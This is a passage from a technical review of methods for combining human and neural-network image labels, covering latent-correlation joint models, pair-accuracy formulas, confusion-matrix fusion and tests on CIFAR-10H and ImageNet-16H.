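Steyvers and colleagues call ρ the latent correlation. Suppose the photograph shows a bear, the person and the network both have *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and a spread of 1, and ρ is 0.33. The person's score for "dog" is 0.9, perhaps because the noise has blurred the animal's ears. That is 1.9 above the average for a wrong label. The network's expected score for "dog" is then higher too, by 0.33 × 1.9, or about 0.6, which raises it from −1 to about −0.4. If ρ were zero, the person's score would not help predict the network's, and the joint model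 would assume conditional independence, as the fusion formula does.

The second step turns scores into confidence. It puts each score through the logistic function, e^λ / (1 + e^λ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, then scales the results so that they add up to 1 across the labels. The network outputs these probabilities, but the person's are not observed.

Next, the person names a label. People do not always pick the option they find most likely, so the joint model makes the choice random, with

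P(person names *j*) = exp(γⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(γₖ / τ)

where γⱼ is the person's hidden confidence in label *j* and τ sets the amount of noise. These are the figures for the bear photograph with invented scores and τ = 0.1:

| Label | Person's score | Person's hidden confidence | Chance that the person names it | Network's score | Network's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear (true) | 0.4 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 1.8 | 0.56 |
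| Dog | 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.65 | −0.3 | 0.28 |
| Cat | −1.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −1.1 | 0.16 |

With τ = 0.02, the chance of "dog" would rise to 97%.

The last step turns the person's hidden confidence into a rating of "low", "medium" or "high" with an ordered probit, a standard statistical model for answers that have an order but no natural units. The model divides the confidence scale into three intervals at two cut points and adds normally distributed noise to the person's confidence. The interval that contains the result determines the rating. Suppose the cut points are 0.4 and 0.7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A person who names "dog" with a hidden confidence of 0.46 will say "medium" 72% of the time, "low" 27% and "high" 1%. The rating depends only on the confidence in the chosen label, so if the same person had named "bear", at 0.39, the most likely rating would have been "low".

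Steyvers and colleagues use the same procedure for the other pairs that the pair test needs. They leave out the last two steps for a pair of networks, and apply those steps to each person separately for a pair of people.

### Working back to the true label

Using the joint model means working backwards from the recorded data to infer the unknowns. The data are the person's label and rating and the network's probabilities for every photograph, plus the true labels for a training set. The unknowns are the true labels of the test photographs, the person's hidden scores, the latent correlation and all the other parameters.

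The fusion formula needed one multiplication per class. The joint model requires adding up the probability of every set of hidden scores that could have led a person to say "dog, medium", and no simple formula gives that sum. Steyvers and colleagues therefore use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of algorithms that move at random through possible values of the unknowns and visit each combination roughly in proportion to its probability. Each combination includes one possible true label for every test photograph. If a photograph's label is "bear" in 3,000 of 4,000 visited combinations, the probability that it shows a bear is about 0.75.

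The latent correlation changes how much the person's answer counts. In the example, the network's score for "dog" was −0.3. If the animal is a bear, "dog" is a wrong label and −0.3 is a little high for one, so the person's expected score for "dog" rises from −1 to −0.77. If the animal is a dog, −0.3 is very low for a true label, so the person's expected score falls from 2 to 1.24. The gap between the two expected scores shrinks from 3 to 2, while the spread around each narrows only from 1 to 0.94, so the person's answer of "dog" is weaker evidence for a dog than it would be with no correlation. The gap shrinks by the same amount when the network also favours "dog", which is how the joint model avoids double counting.

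The algorithm uses the rating to estimate how strong the person's hidden confidence was. When two people disagree and one is more confident, the joint model infers that the more confident person is more likely to be right, whereas a plain vote would be a tie.

For each photograph, a network provides sixteen probabilities, while a person provides only one label and one confidence rating. Steyvers and colleagues could therefore estimate the correlation between two networks precisely, but their estimates for pairs that included a person were less certain.

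They also fitted one set of parameters for all the people together. The 145 participants each labelled 200 photographs, spread over sixteen classes and four levels of noise. That is about three photographs per class at each level, too few to tell one person's habits from another's. With shared parameters, a "high" from a careful person counts as much as a "high" from someone who says it every time. Steyvers and colleagues note that the framework could include separate parameters for each person if there were more data.

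### The accuracy of a pair

The same assumptions lead to a formula for how accurate a pair should be. With *K* classes, it is

*A* = ∫ Φ(*x*)^(*K*−1) φ(*x* − *r*) d*x*

where φ is the standard normal curve, Φ(*x*) is the area under it to the left of *x*, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. The number *r* is the strength of the pair, and has nothing to do with the confidence ratios in the theorem of Kerrigan and colleagues.

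The integral comes from adding the two parties' scores for each label, with the best possible weights, and picking the label with the highest total. After rescaling, the totals have a standard deviation of 1 and an average of zero for a wrong label and *r* for the true one. The factor φ(*x* − *r*) is the probability density of a total of *x* for the true label, and Φ(*x*)^(*K*−1) is the chance that the totals for all the wrong labels fall below *x*. When *r* is zero, the true label scores no higher on average than the wrong ones, so the accuracy is 1/*K*. Accuracy always increases with *r*, so comparing two pairs only requires comparing their values of *r*.

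The strength depends on the members' scores and on their latent correlation:

*r*(two people) = (*aₕ* / σₕ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

*r*(two networks) = (*aₘ* / σₘ) × √(2 / (1 + ρ))

*r*(person and network) = (1/σ) × √((*aₕ*² + *aₘ*² − 2ρ*aₕaₘ*) / (1 − ρ²))

Each ρ is the correlation for that kind of pair. The last line is a slightly rearranged version of the published formula.

To simplify these expressions, Steyvers and colleagues assume that the two people are exchangeable, meaning that they have the same ability and the same statistical relationship to everyone else, and that the two networks are too. The formula for the mixed pair uses a single σ, so the person's and the network's scores have the same spread. The expressions also omit *b*, which is equivalent to setting the average score for a wrong label to zero. The ratio *a*/σ then measures a party's ability, which equals its strength when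 it works alone. The bear example had *b* = −1, so the corresponding ability is (2 + 1) / 1 = 3.

The formula also leaves out the noise in the person's choice and the cut points for the ratings. It therefore describes a combination that uses the person's hidden scores for every label. A real combination has only the person's chosen label and confidence rating, such as "dog, medium", so the predicted accuracy is best read as an upper limit for any pair that includes a person. A pair of networks loses no information in this way, so the formula somewhat favors the human-machine pair when the two are compared.

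The ideas behind the formula appear in two earlier papers. *Psychoacoustic models of group signal detection* (Sorkin and Dai, 1993) shows that how well an ideal group of listeners detects a signal depends on the number of listeners, the correlation between their observations and their individual sensitivities. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that, when errors are jointly normal, a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. For two equally able parties, that number is 2 / (1 + ρ). With a correlation of 0.62, two people provide as much information as about 1.23 independent people.

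### When the mixed pair wins

Steyvers and colleagues used latent correlations of 0.33 between a person and a network, 0.62 between two people and 0.71 between two networks in their theoretical predictions. These are close to the values they estimated from the image data. The first case below assumes that every person and network has an ability of 1.5. The accuracies come from evaluating the integral for sixteen classes.

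| Who answers | Latent correlation | Strength *r* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person or one network | – | 1.50 | 42% |
| Two networks | 0.71 | 1.62 | 46% |
| Two people | 0.62 | 1.67 | 48% |
| One person and one network | 0.33 | 1.84 | 54% |

The mixed pair passes the pair test. Since all the members are equally good, its whole advantage comes from the lower correlation.

Now raise the network's ability to 2.5 and leave the person's at 1.5.

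| Who answers | Strength *r* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1.50 | 42% |
| Two people | 1.67 | 48% |
| One network | 2.50 | 75% |
| One person and one network | 2.60 | 78% |
| Two networks | 2.70 | 80% |

The mixed pair still beats the network alone, so it shows complementarity in the ordinary sense. But it fails the pair test, because a second network of the same quality would have helped more than the person did, even though two networks make much more similar mistakes than a person and a network do.

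Steyvers and colleagues plot the combinations of human and machine accuracy for which the theory predicts that the mixed pair will win. These combinations form a fairly narrow band around equal accuracy. Solving the formulas with the same three correlations shows that the network's ability must be between about 0.79 and 1.39 times the person's to fall within this band. If the person is right 42% of the time on sixteen classes, the network's accuracy must be between about 32% and 62%. If the person is right 87% of the time, the range is about 71% to 98%.

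Below the band's lower edge, a person would do better paired with a second person than with the network, and above the upper edge, the network would do better paired with a second network than with a person. If the person's and network's scores were uncorrelated, the band would widen to between 0.48 and 2.43 times the person's ability. It would still have edges because even independent predictions add little if they are inaccurate enough.

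The band also depends on how similar people are to each other and how similar networks are to each other. Two networks that are more highly correlated make a weaker pair, which makes the test easier for the mixed pair to pass. The mixed pair can therefore pass without improving if the members of the competing pairs become more alike.

### What the second party adds

The pair test can hide how much the weaker party contributes. A rearrangement of the paper's formula for the mixed pair shows this directly. With σ = 1, the formula is the same as

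*r*² = *aₘ*² + (*aₕ* − ρ*aₘ*)² / (1 − ρ²)

This form follows from the published one by algebra, though it does not appear in the paper. The first term is the squared strength of the network alone. The second is what the person adds, and it can't be negative because it is a square divided by a positive number. If the person's ability is 1.5 and the network's is 2.5, the two terms are 6.25 and 0.51, and the square root of their sum is the 2.60 in the table.

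So if the abilities and the correlation are known, and the rule uses them correctly, adding a second party never makes the predictions worse. Adding the person to the network makes no difference only when *aₕ* = ρ*aₘ*. The person's scores are then related to the truth only through their correlation with the network's scores, so they add no information beyond the network's. For a network with an ability of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.33, this happens at a human ability of about 0.83.

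Byun and Wilder prove a similar result for numerical forecasts scored by squared error. They take the AI's forecast and remove the part that one could predict from the person's forecast. If the remainder correlates with the truth, and all the correlations are known, some rule that uses both forecasts beats the best rule that uses only the person's. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) model a person who receives advice from an AI system. Whether the advice helps depends mainly on two forces, one of which is a related quantity, the value of the AI's information beyond what the person already knows.

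Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for yes/no decisions. They claim that above a certain correlation no rule based on the two answers and their confidence can beat the better party, and they put this limit at 0.8 for two parties who are each 80% accurate. Their correlation measures whether the parties are wrong on the same cases, so one can't compare it directly with the latent correlation. The limit is hard to reconcile with their own proof, which places it where using confidence to settle disagreements is no better than always following the more accurate party. Two equally accurate parties are each right in half of their disagreements, so confidence that is even slightly informative about who is right will produce a gain. With normally distributed scores, that information disappears only when the correlation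 reaches 1. The formula of Steyvers and colleagues gives the same result, since √(2 / (1 + ρ)) is greater than 1 for every smaller correlation. The gain can be tiny, though. At a latent correlation of 0.95, two parties who each have an ability of 1.5 have a combined strength of 1.52.

### When more correlation helps

Steyvers and colleagues show that increasing the correlation ρ between the person and the network makes them a worse team only while ρ is smaller than the ratio of the lower ability to the higher one. Above that ratio, more correlation makes the team better.

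With abilities of 1.5 and 2.5, the ratio is 0.6. The table gives the best relative weights. When σ = 1, these are *aₕ* − ρ*aₘ* for the person's score and *aₘ* − ρ*aₕ* for the network's.

| Latent correlation | Weight on the person | Weight on the network | Strength *r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 2.92 |
| 0.33 | 0.68 | 2.01 | 2.60 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1.60 | 2.50 |
| 0.80 | −0.50 | 1.30 | 2.64 |
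| 0.90 | −0.75 | 1.15 | 3.03 |

At a correlation of 0.6 the person's scores have no weight. Above 0.6 their weight is negative, so the best rule subtracts them from the network's scores. If the blur in a photograph raises both parties' scores for "dog", and the person's scores reflect the blur more than the animal, subtracting them removes some of the blur's effect from the network's scores. The more closely the two parties' errors match, the more of the error the subtraction removes.

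It would be risky to build a system on this property of the formula. The subtraction needs the person's score for every label, but an actual person gives only a label and a rating. It also needs an accurate estimate of the correlation. If someone used the weights for a correlation of 0.9 when the true value was 0.33, the strength would fall to about 1.53, below the 2.50 that the network achieves alone. The guarantee that adding a second party never hurts holds only when the parameters are known, and Byun and Wilder show that only a much weaker guarantee holds when a decision-maker is unsure how good the AI is.

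When the two parties have equal ability, the ratio is 1 and more correlation is always harmful. Steyvers and colleagues therefore reach the conventional conclusion that AI advice should be accurate and as independent as possible of human judgment. They suggest building systems that make predictions by different mechanisms from people's, or changing what the systems learn to optimise. They point out that much cognitive science has the opposite aim of making computer models process information the way people do.

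### The joint model and the confusion matrix compared

The two methods come from overlapping teams and work on the same kind of photographs, but their simplifications are nearly opposite.

| | Confusion-matrix rule | Joint model |
|---|---|---|
| What the person gives | A label | A label and a rating |
| Dependence between the parties | None, once the true class is known | One latent correlation |
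| The person's typical mistakes | A separate rate for every pair of classes | All wrong labels alike, in the basic version |
| Whose behaviour it describes | One labeller | An average person |
| Quantities to fit for 16 classes | 257 | 11 |
| Fitting | Counting, plus a search for one temperature | MCMC |

The eleven parameters in the equations are two averages and a spread for each party, the correlation, two cut points, and one noise parameter each for the choice and the rating. This number does not grow with the number of classes. Kerrigan and colleagues had avoided a joint model partly because of the parameters it would need. This joint model needs far fewer parameters than their confusion matrix, but it makes stronger assumptions about what people's confidence looks like.

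Under those assumptions, every wrong label has the same average score in the basic version, so the model cannot distinguish a person who often calls cats dogs from one whose mistakes are random. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also tested versions with a class-specific error model, which corrects for human and machine errors and biases on individual labels, but these versions have more parameters to estimate.

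Both methods correct for an overconfident network. The joint model does so without a temperature for the network. When there is no correlation, it weights the network's score for a label in proportion to (*aₘ* − *bₘ*) / σₘ², which plays roughly the same role as 1/*T*. If a network often gives high scores to wrong labels, the fitted gap *aₘ* − *bₘ* will be small or the fitted spread σₘ large, so its scores will count for less.

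The two methods differ more in the data they need than you would expect from their parameter counts. The confusion-matrix rule can use separate photographs for the person and the network, and replacing the network requires fitting only one new number. The joint model needs both to answer on the same photographs so that the correlation between their confidence can be estimated, and this correlation must be estimated again for a new network. Kerrigan and colleagues found that ten labelled photographs could be enough for their method with their priors. Steyvers and colleagues tested their model by fourfold cross-validation, so each fit used the ground truth for three-quarters of the photographs.

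The joint model also takes much more computing. Besides the eleven parameters, the algorithm has to handle the person's hidden scores, of which there are 19,200 for 1,200 photographs with sixteen labels. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, rebuilt the model for their own comparisons. They replaced the ordered probit with the nearly identical ordered logit, for which software was available, and reproduced the original results. They describe the model as computationally demanding and hard to extend beyond two members, and report that it ran orders of magnitude slower than their alternative, a logistic regression that takes seconds on a desktop computer.

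That regression gives each team member one input per case. The input's size is the member's confidence and its sign shows which option the member chose, so each additional member only requires one more input and weight. The regression accepts confidence on any numerical scale, but the joint model needs ordered categories, so ratings made on a slider must first be divided into steps. Yáñez and colleagues suspect that this loses useful information, but say a different formulation of the Bayesian model might avoid the problem.

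The confusion matrix better suits a single labeller who has many recorded labels and a strong tendency to confuse particular classes, and it is far easier to fit. The joint model better suits a pool of people who each label a few cases and can report their confidence. It also estimates the latent correlation, which the confusion-matrix rule cannot do because it assumes that human and machine predictions are independent given the true class. That estimate makes it possible to predict whether a person would gain more from being paired with a network or with a second person.

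## Tests on recorded image labels

The Irvine researchers tested both methods on images that people had already labelled without seeing any network's output. They then combined these labels with each network's predictions in turn. Because the labels are recorded, researchers can test any number of networks and combination rules without recruiting people again. Much of the later literature reuses the same two datasets, CIFAR-10H and ImageNet-16H.

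### The two datasets

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, built CIFAR-10H to train networks on the spread of people's answers instead of on a single correct label. It has 511,400 labels for 10,000 colour pictures, an average of 51 per picture. The pictures are 32 pixels square and fall into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. The 2,571 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each labelled 200 pictures, 20 from each class, for $1.50, and was told to be as quick and accurate as possible. An obvious picture came up every 20 trials as a check on attention, and Peterson and colleagues dropped the 14 people who scored below 75% on these checks. The task is easy for people. Everyone gave the same label on about 35% of the pictures, according to *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions*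 (2022).

Steyvers and colleagues designed ImageNet-16H to be harder. They took 1,200 photographs, 75 from each of sixteen classes, and made four versions of each with different amounts of phase noise. A photograph can be broken down into waves of light and dark of different widths, and phase noise shifts each wave by a random angle, up to 80, 95, 110 or 125 degrees depending on the version. 145 people, also from Mechanical Turk, labeled the resulting 4,800 pictures and rated their confidence in each label. They supplied 28,997 labels, at least six per picture.

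### The fusion formula on both datasets

Kerrigan and colleagues sampled human labels from these pools, fitted the fusion formula on 70% of the data and measured its errors on the other 30%. On CIFAR-10H, the error rates were 4.62% for the human labels, 6.10% for the ResNet-164 network and 2.85% for the fused predictions. On ImageNet-16H at the lowest noise level, they were 9.99% for the human labels, 11.1% for the VGG-19 network and 6.62% for the fused predictions. The human labels were more accurate than the network on both datasets, and fusion reduced their error rate by more than a third.

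The paper's appendix covers more networks and averages over 25 random splits of the data. It gives slightly lower fused error rates for the same two pairs, 2.78% and 6.03%. These are its results for CIFAR-10H, where the person's error rate was 4.62% throughout:

| Network | Network alone | Fused, using only the network's top label | Fused, using its probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 11.28% | 4.70% | 3.83% |
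| ResNet-164 | 6.10% | 4.71% | 2.78% |
| PreResNet-164 | 5.00% | 4.36% | 2.43% |
| DenseNet-BC | 3.25% | 3.39% | 2.01% |

Adding even ResNet-110, which made more than twice as many mistakes as the person, lowered the error rate. The third column shows the two-matrix method, which was almost useless here. With three of the four networks, it did slightly worse than the person or the network alone, whichever was more accurate. When two good labellers disagree about a small picture, you can seldom tell from their labels alone which of them is right, but you often can from the network's confidence.

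On ImageNet-16H the two-matrix method did better, though it needed a large number of labelled examples. These are the error rates with VGG-19:

| Noise | Person | VGG-19 | Fused, top label only | Fused, with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 9.99% | 11.10% | 6.78% | 6.03% |
| 95 | 14.07% | 12.58% | 9.01% | 7.89% |
| 110 | 22.99% | 15.51% | 14.07% | 11.62% |
| 125 | 39.76% | 22.07% | 21.89% | 19.63% |

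Temperature scaling accounted for part of the gain. At the lowest noise, the fused error rate was 7.52% with the network's raw probabilities and 6.03% with scaled ones. At the highest noise, scaling made no real difference (19.45% without it and 19.63% with it).

### Learning from ten labelled pictures

Kerrigan and colleagues also varied the number of labelled pictures used for fitting. With as few as ten, the fusion formula had a lower error rate than either the person or the network.

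With so little data, the confusion matrix comes almost entirely from the prior, so a rough guess at how reliable people are was enough to produce a gain on these pictures. When Kerrigan and colleagues left out the priors, fitting took more data.

The one-parameter matrix usually settled at a higher error rate than the full matrix. Logistic regression eventually became more accurate than the fusion formula on ImageNet-16H, but never did on CIFAR-10H. The version that uses no ground truth ended up more accurate than either the human or the AI alone.

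### Calibration before and after fusion

A fused prediction is also a probability, and users may want to rely on it. Kerrigan and colleagues used the expected calibration error to measure how closely these probabilities match actual accuracy. They sorted the predictions by confidence into 15 equal groups and averaged the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the groups. An error of 5% means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. The table gives the results after fitting on about 5,000 labelled examples.

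| Network and data | Raw network | After temperature scaling | After fusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-10H | 5.23% | 2.99% | 1.76% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-10H | 2.98% | 1.89% | 1.39% |
| VGG-19, noise 80 | 8.54% | 7.15% | 4.01% |
| VGG-19, noise 110 | 9.76% | 7.24% | 6.07% |
| VGG-19, noise 125 | 11.81% | 7.29% | 8.46% |

Ten labelled examples gave nearly the same results as 5,000 in most cases. Fusion generally improved calibration, as the paper concludes, but on the noisiest pictures (last row) the fused predictions were less well calibrated than the scaled network's own. The same happened with a second network, GoogLeNet, at the two highest noise levels. Human and network labels depended on each other most on these pictures, so the likely cause is double counting. A second round of temperature scaling, applied to the fused probabilities, cut the calibration error in the last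 row to 4.49% without reducing accuracy.

### Measured correlations and the pair test

Steyvers and colleagues used the same noisy photographs to test whether a person paired with a network does better than a pair of people or a pair of networks. They took five networks (AlexNet, DenseNet161, GoogLeNet, ResNet152 and VGG-19) and gave each four amounts of training on noisy pictures, from none to ten passes through the data. The resulting networks ranged from much worse than people to somewhat better.

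People and networks often made mistakes on different photographs. For some photographs, all six people had low confidence in their answers and at most one was right, but at least four of the five networks were right. For others, all six people were right and highly confident, but at most one network was right.

The latent correlations show the same pattern across the whole collection. At the lowest noise, after one pass of training, the correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two networks. The pattern remained when Steyvers and colleagues reduced each network's output to a single rating like a person's, to check whether differences in how people and networks report confidence caused the low correlation for mixed pairs.

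Other data provide some support. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) found that people's decisions correlated more with other people's than with a machine's in five domains, including deepfake detection. However, the gap was only 0.09 for deepfakes, and it was slightly reversed in a sixth dataset, on whether offenders would be rearrested.

Steyvers and colleagues then ran the pair test 320 times, using every combination of four noise levels, four amounts of training and twenty ways of choosing a network and a second network to compare it with. The mixed pair did best only when the person and the network had similar accuracy, roughly within the narrow band the theory predicts. Within that band, adding a less accurate network to a person sometimes helped more than adding a second person, and the same was true of adding a less accurate person, rather than a second network, to a network.

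AlexNet, the weakest of the five networks, fell outside the band. A person paired with AlexNet did not always do better than two people, because the network's low accuracy outweighed the advantage of making mistakes that differ from people's.

The 320 comparisons all use the same 1,200 photographs, 145 people and five network designs, so they aren't independent. They show the shape of the band well for this task, but they can't establish how wide it would be for another.

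### What each kind of information adds

The joint model uses three kinds of information beyond the two labels: the person's confidence rating, the network's probabilities, and an error model for the mistakes each tends to make on particular classes. Steyvers and colleagues removed these three in every combination and measured the accuracy of the human–network pair, averaged over the five networks.

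| Error model | Human confidence | Network confidence | Noise 80 | Noise 95 | Noise 110 | Noise 125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 93.3% | 90.6% | 85.0% | 74.8% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 92.7% | 89.9% | 84.1% | 72.2% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 92.8% | 90.2% | 84.4% | 73.8% |
| No | No | Yes | 92.5% | 89.5% | 83.0% | 70.7% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 91.1% | 88.3% | 82.3% | 70.1% |
| No | Yes | No | 90.3% | 87.6% | 81.5% | 68.6% |
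| Yes | No | No | 90.1% | 87.2% | 80.5% | 67.4% |
| No | No | No | 89.5% | 85.8% | 76.9% | 63.6% |

Removing all three lowered accuracy by 3.8 percentage points at the lowest noise and 11.2 at the highest. In a statistical analysis of all the conditions, the network's confidence had the largest effect, about two and a half times that of either of the others, which were roughly equal. Steyvers and colleagues think this is partly because people rated only one label.

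They recommend asking people for confidence ratings as a simple way to improve a hybrid system. When the system had neither of the other two kinds of information, the ratings raised accuracy on the noisiest pictures by 5 percentage points, from 63.6% to 68.6%. When it already had both, they added 1 point on the noisiest pictures and half a point on the least noisy. The smaller gains are the relevant ones for most real systems, because recording a network's probabilities takes no extra work.

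### What this design can and cannot show

The people who made the recorded labels couldn't have copied the network, so any gain from combining their labels with the network's comes from information in the two sets of answers. For the same reason, these tests don't measure how people behave once they see a network's answer, or whether they work as carefully when they know that a computer will merge their label with another.

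The people were also hurried crowd workers, paid $1.50 for about 15 minutes of clicking. They had little reason to study a doubtful picture, and more careful people would leave fewer errors for the network to correct. The noise in ImageNet-16H gives the networks a further advantage, because Kerrigan and colleagues trained theirs on 261,168 pictures with the same kind of distortion, which few of the participants can have seen before. Phase noise is also unlike most of what makes real images hard to classify, such as an unusual disease or an object half out of view.

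A less obvious limitation is that the fusion formula describes one labeller, while these tests fit its confusion matrix to labels from many people. Nobody in CIFAR-10H labelled more than 20 pictures of a class, which is too few to estimate a personal matrix, so the fitted matrix describes the crowd's average habits. A hospital would want the matrix of a particular radiologist, whose mistakes might be more regular than a crowd's and therefore easier to correct. The published results don't show how much a personal matrix would help. The samples are also smaller than they look, because the roughly 2,200 test cases at each noise level of ImageNet-16H come from at most 1,200 photographs, which appear several times with different people's labels.

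### Newer models, and models far ahead of the person

The networks in both papers date from 2012 to 2017. No published test appears to have fused either dataset's labels with a current vision model. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* (2025) still used VGG-19, and so did Nalisnick and colleagues when they returned to ImageNet-16H in 2026. In the 2026 test, the best-calibrated network never gave the best fusion. Mallela and colleagues used networks that were only 57% and 43% accurate, with human labels simulated at chosen levels of accuracy.

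Newer vision models still make different mistakes from people. *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark of distorted pictures for models trained on web-scale data, measured error consistency. This is 0 if two parties fail on the same pictures no more often than their accuracies would produce by chance, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same ones. It was 0.15 to 0.45 between people and various families of models. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed 52 networks and found that each network's confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours, so error consistency is a poor guide to which network would best complement a person. Different mistakes also do not guarantee that combining predictions will help if the person makes far more of them than the model.

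The 2021 results suggest that fusion still helps as the person falls further behind the model, but by less. On ImageNet-16H, noise lowers people's accuracy more than VGG-19's. Fusion removed 46% of the network's errors at the lowest noise level, where the two were about equally accurate, 37% and 25% at the next two levels, and 11% at the highest, where the person was 18 points behind. Part of the decline may come from noise also making the two sets of answers more dependent on each other.

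Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, returned to CIFAR-10H with seven highly accurate classifiers. They split the ten-class task into yes/no tasks, such as "cat or not", and estimated that the person's answer would not change the decision in 94.5% to 96.9% of the strongest disagreements. The paper's main experiment defines these as the tenth of cases in which the model gives the person's answer the lowest probability. If the same definition applies here, most of that tenth must be cases in which the person and the model agreed, because a person who mislabels 4.62% of the pictures gives a wrong yes/no answer only about 0.9% of the time. The finding shows that such an accurate model leaves few decisions for a person to change, but it is much weaker evidence about how useful the person is when the two actually disagree.

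The most direct evidence on unequal partners comes from face matching, where people and machines judge whether two photographs show the same person. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) used recorded ratings from 73 people, 27 of them forensic face examiners, who had all judged the same 84 pairs of photographs. The study averaged each person's rating with the machine's similarity score after putting both on the same scale. Each combination used one person's complete record rather than a composite of several people's. The study measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair.

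The machine, a network from 2015, scored 0.947, better than most of the participants. Averaging helped when the person's score was within about 0.092 of the machine's, so someone who scored 0.855 could still improve the machine's result. When the gap was larger, averaging usually hurt, and 24.66% of all human–machine pairs did worse than the machine alone. In a second test, with 184 people, 20 harder pairs of photographs and a network from 2017, the limit was a gap of 0.188.

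These limits arise partly because a plain average gives a poor judge as much weight as a good one. A rule that weighted each party by its reliability could reduce the weaker one's influence instead of excluding it. Phillips and colleagues dealt with the problem by averaging only inside the limit and using the machine alone outside it. This raised the mean AUC from 0.962 for indiscriminate averaging to 0.969, and no result fell below the machine's 0.947. They chose the limit using the same people they scored, so the improvement would probably be smaller for new people.

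For the most accurate models, errors in the reference labels are also an obstacle. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators re-examined 2,972 difficult ImageNet pictures and compared the reference labels with the answers of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. On about half of the pictures, they accepted GPT-4o's answer, either as the only correct label or alongside the reference label. ImageNet-16H uses sixteen broad classes, which are harder to mislabel than ImageNet's thousand narrow ones. But when a model is wrong on only one or two pictures in a hundred, a few bad labels could hide the whole benefit of adding a person, or make it seem that there is a benefit when there isn't.

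## Methods for several people, costly labels and models trained for a team

The fusion formula and the joint model both combine one person's answer with the prediction of a network that is already trained. But a hospital may have several radiologists who make different mistakes and whose time costs money, and its engineers may be able to retrain the network to suit them. Later methods usually relax one or two of these restrictions.

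### One confusion matrix per person

Singh, Jain and Jha (2023), in *On Subset Selection of Multiple Humans To Improve Human-AI Team Accuracy*, extend the fusion formula by giving each person a separate confusion matrix. With *hᵢ* for person *i*'s label and φᵢ for that person's matrix, the probability of class *j* is

P(*j* | *h*₁, …, *hₙ*, *m*) = *p*(*j*) × φ₁(*h*₁ | *j*) × … × φₙ(*hₙ* | *j*) / (the sum of the same product over all classes)

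Each extra person adds one factor to the formula. A careful labeller's answer changes the result more than a careless one's, and the formula can account for one person confusing cats with dogs while another never does.

The formula still assumes conditional independence, which now requires people's errors to be independent of each other's as well as of the model's. In the first bear photograph, the model gave bear 0.95, one person said "dog", and the fused answer was "bear" at 0.67. If a second person with the same confusion matrix also says "dog", the fused answer becomes "dog" at 0.87, and a third "dog" raises that to 0.99. But if the same blur misled all three people, the second and third answers add no information, and the probability of bear should stay at 0.67. Steyvers and colleagues used a latent correlation of 0.62 between two people and only 0.33 between a person and a network,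 so the assumption is probably less accurate for two people than for a person and a model.

If the matrices were exact, the model calibrated and all errors conditionally independent, adding a person could never lower the formula's average accuracy, but in practice it can. According to *Combining Human AI Predictions*, a summary of the work on Singh's website, simply adding several people's labels to the model's output can give poor results. One reason is double counting, and another is that errors in the matrices multiply. Suppose five people each call 6% of bears "dog", but small samples put each person's rate at 3%. If all five say "dog", the formula overstates the evidence against a bear by a factor of 2⁵, or 32.

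Singh and colleagues therefore select a subset of people for each picture. For each class, their algorithm finds the people whose answers would have had a probability above one half if that class were the true one. It converts those probabilities to odds, multiplies them together, and picks the class with the largest product. It then combines the model's probabilities with the labels from only the people it found for that class.

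For people who are right more than half the time on every class, this amounts to keeping those who agree with the best-supported answer and dropping everyone else, which can change the result. Suppose five people are each 70% accurate on three classes, with mistakes spread evenly, and the model gives bear 0.80, dog 0.15 and cat 0.05. Three people say "dog" and two say "bear". With all five labels, the formula gives bear 0.53 and dog 0.47. The algorithm drops the two "bear" labels and returns "dog" at 0.95. If the matrices and the model are right, the dropped labels were good evidence, so 0.95 is far too high.

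Singh and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H with a network that was only 56.74% accurate. Some groups had 5, 10 or 15 people, each 70% accurate, and others had 4, 7 or 13 people with accuracies from 50% to 80%. The dataset's real labellers are about 95% accurate, so these groups must have been artificial. According to Singh's summary, the method beat the network alone, the individual people, and the network combined with one person.

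A retest with better networks came out differently. *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts* compared several methods on CIFAR-10H, where one person was about 95.24% accurate:

| Method | DenseNet | ResNet | PreResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 96.29% | 92.70% | 94.41% |
| Network fused with one person | 97.81% | 97.22% | 97.56% |
| Singh and colleagues' subset selection, five people | 95.15% | 95.18% | 95.25% |
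| Singh and colleagues' method based on the most common label, five people | 97.93% | 97.23% | 97.48% |
| Five people choosing from a shortlist | 98.48% | 98.48% | 98.10% |

Subset selection was about as accurate as one person working alone. Its accuracy hardly changed with the network used, although the networks' own accuracies differed by 3.6 percentage points, so the network seems to have had almost no influence on the result. A majority vote of five labellers who erred independently would be more than 99% accurate, so subset selection probably did no better because the labellers shared mistakes or the confusion matrices were poor.

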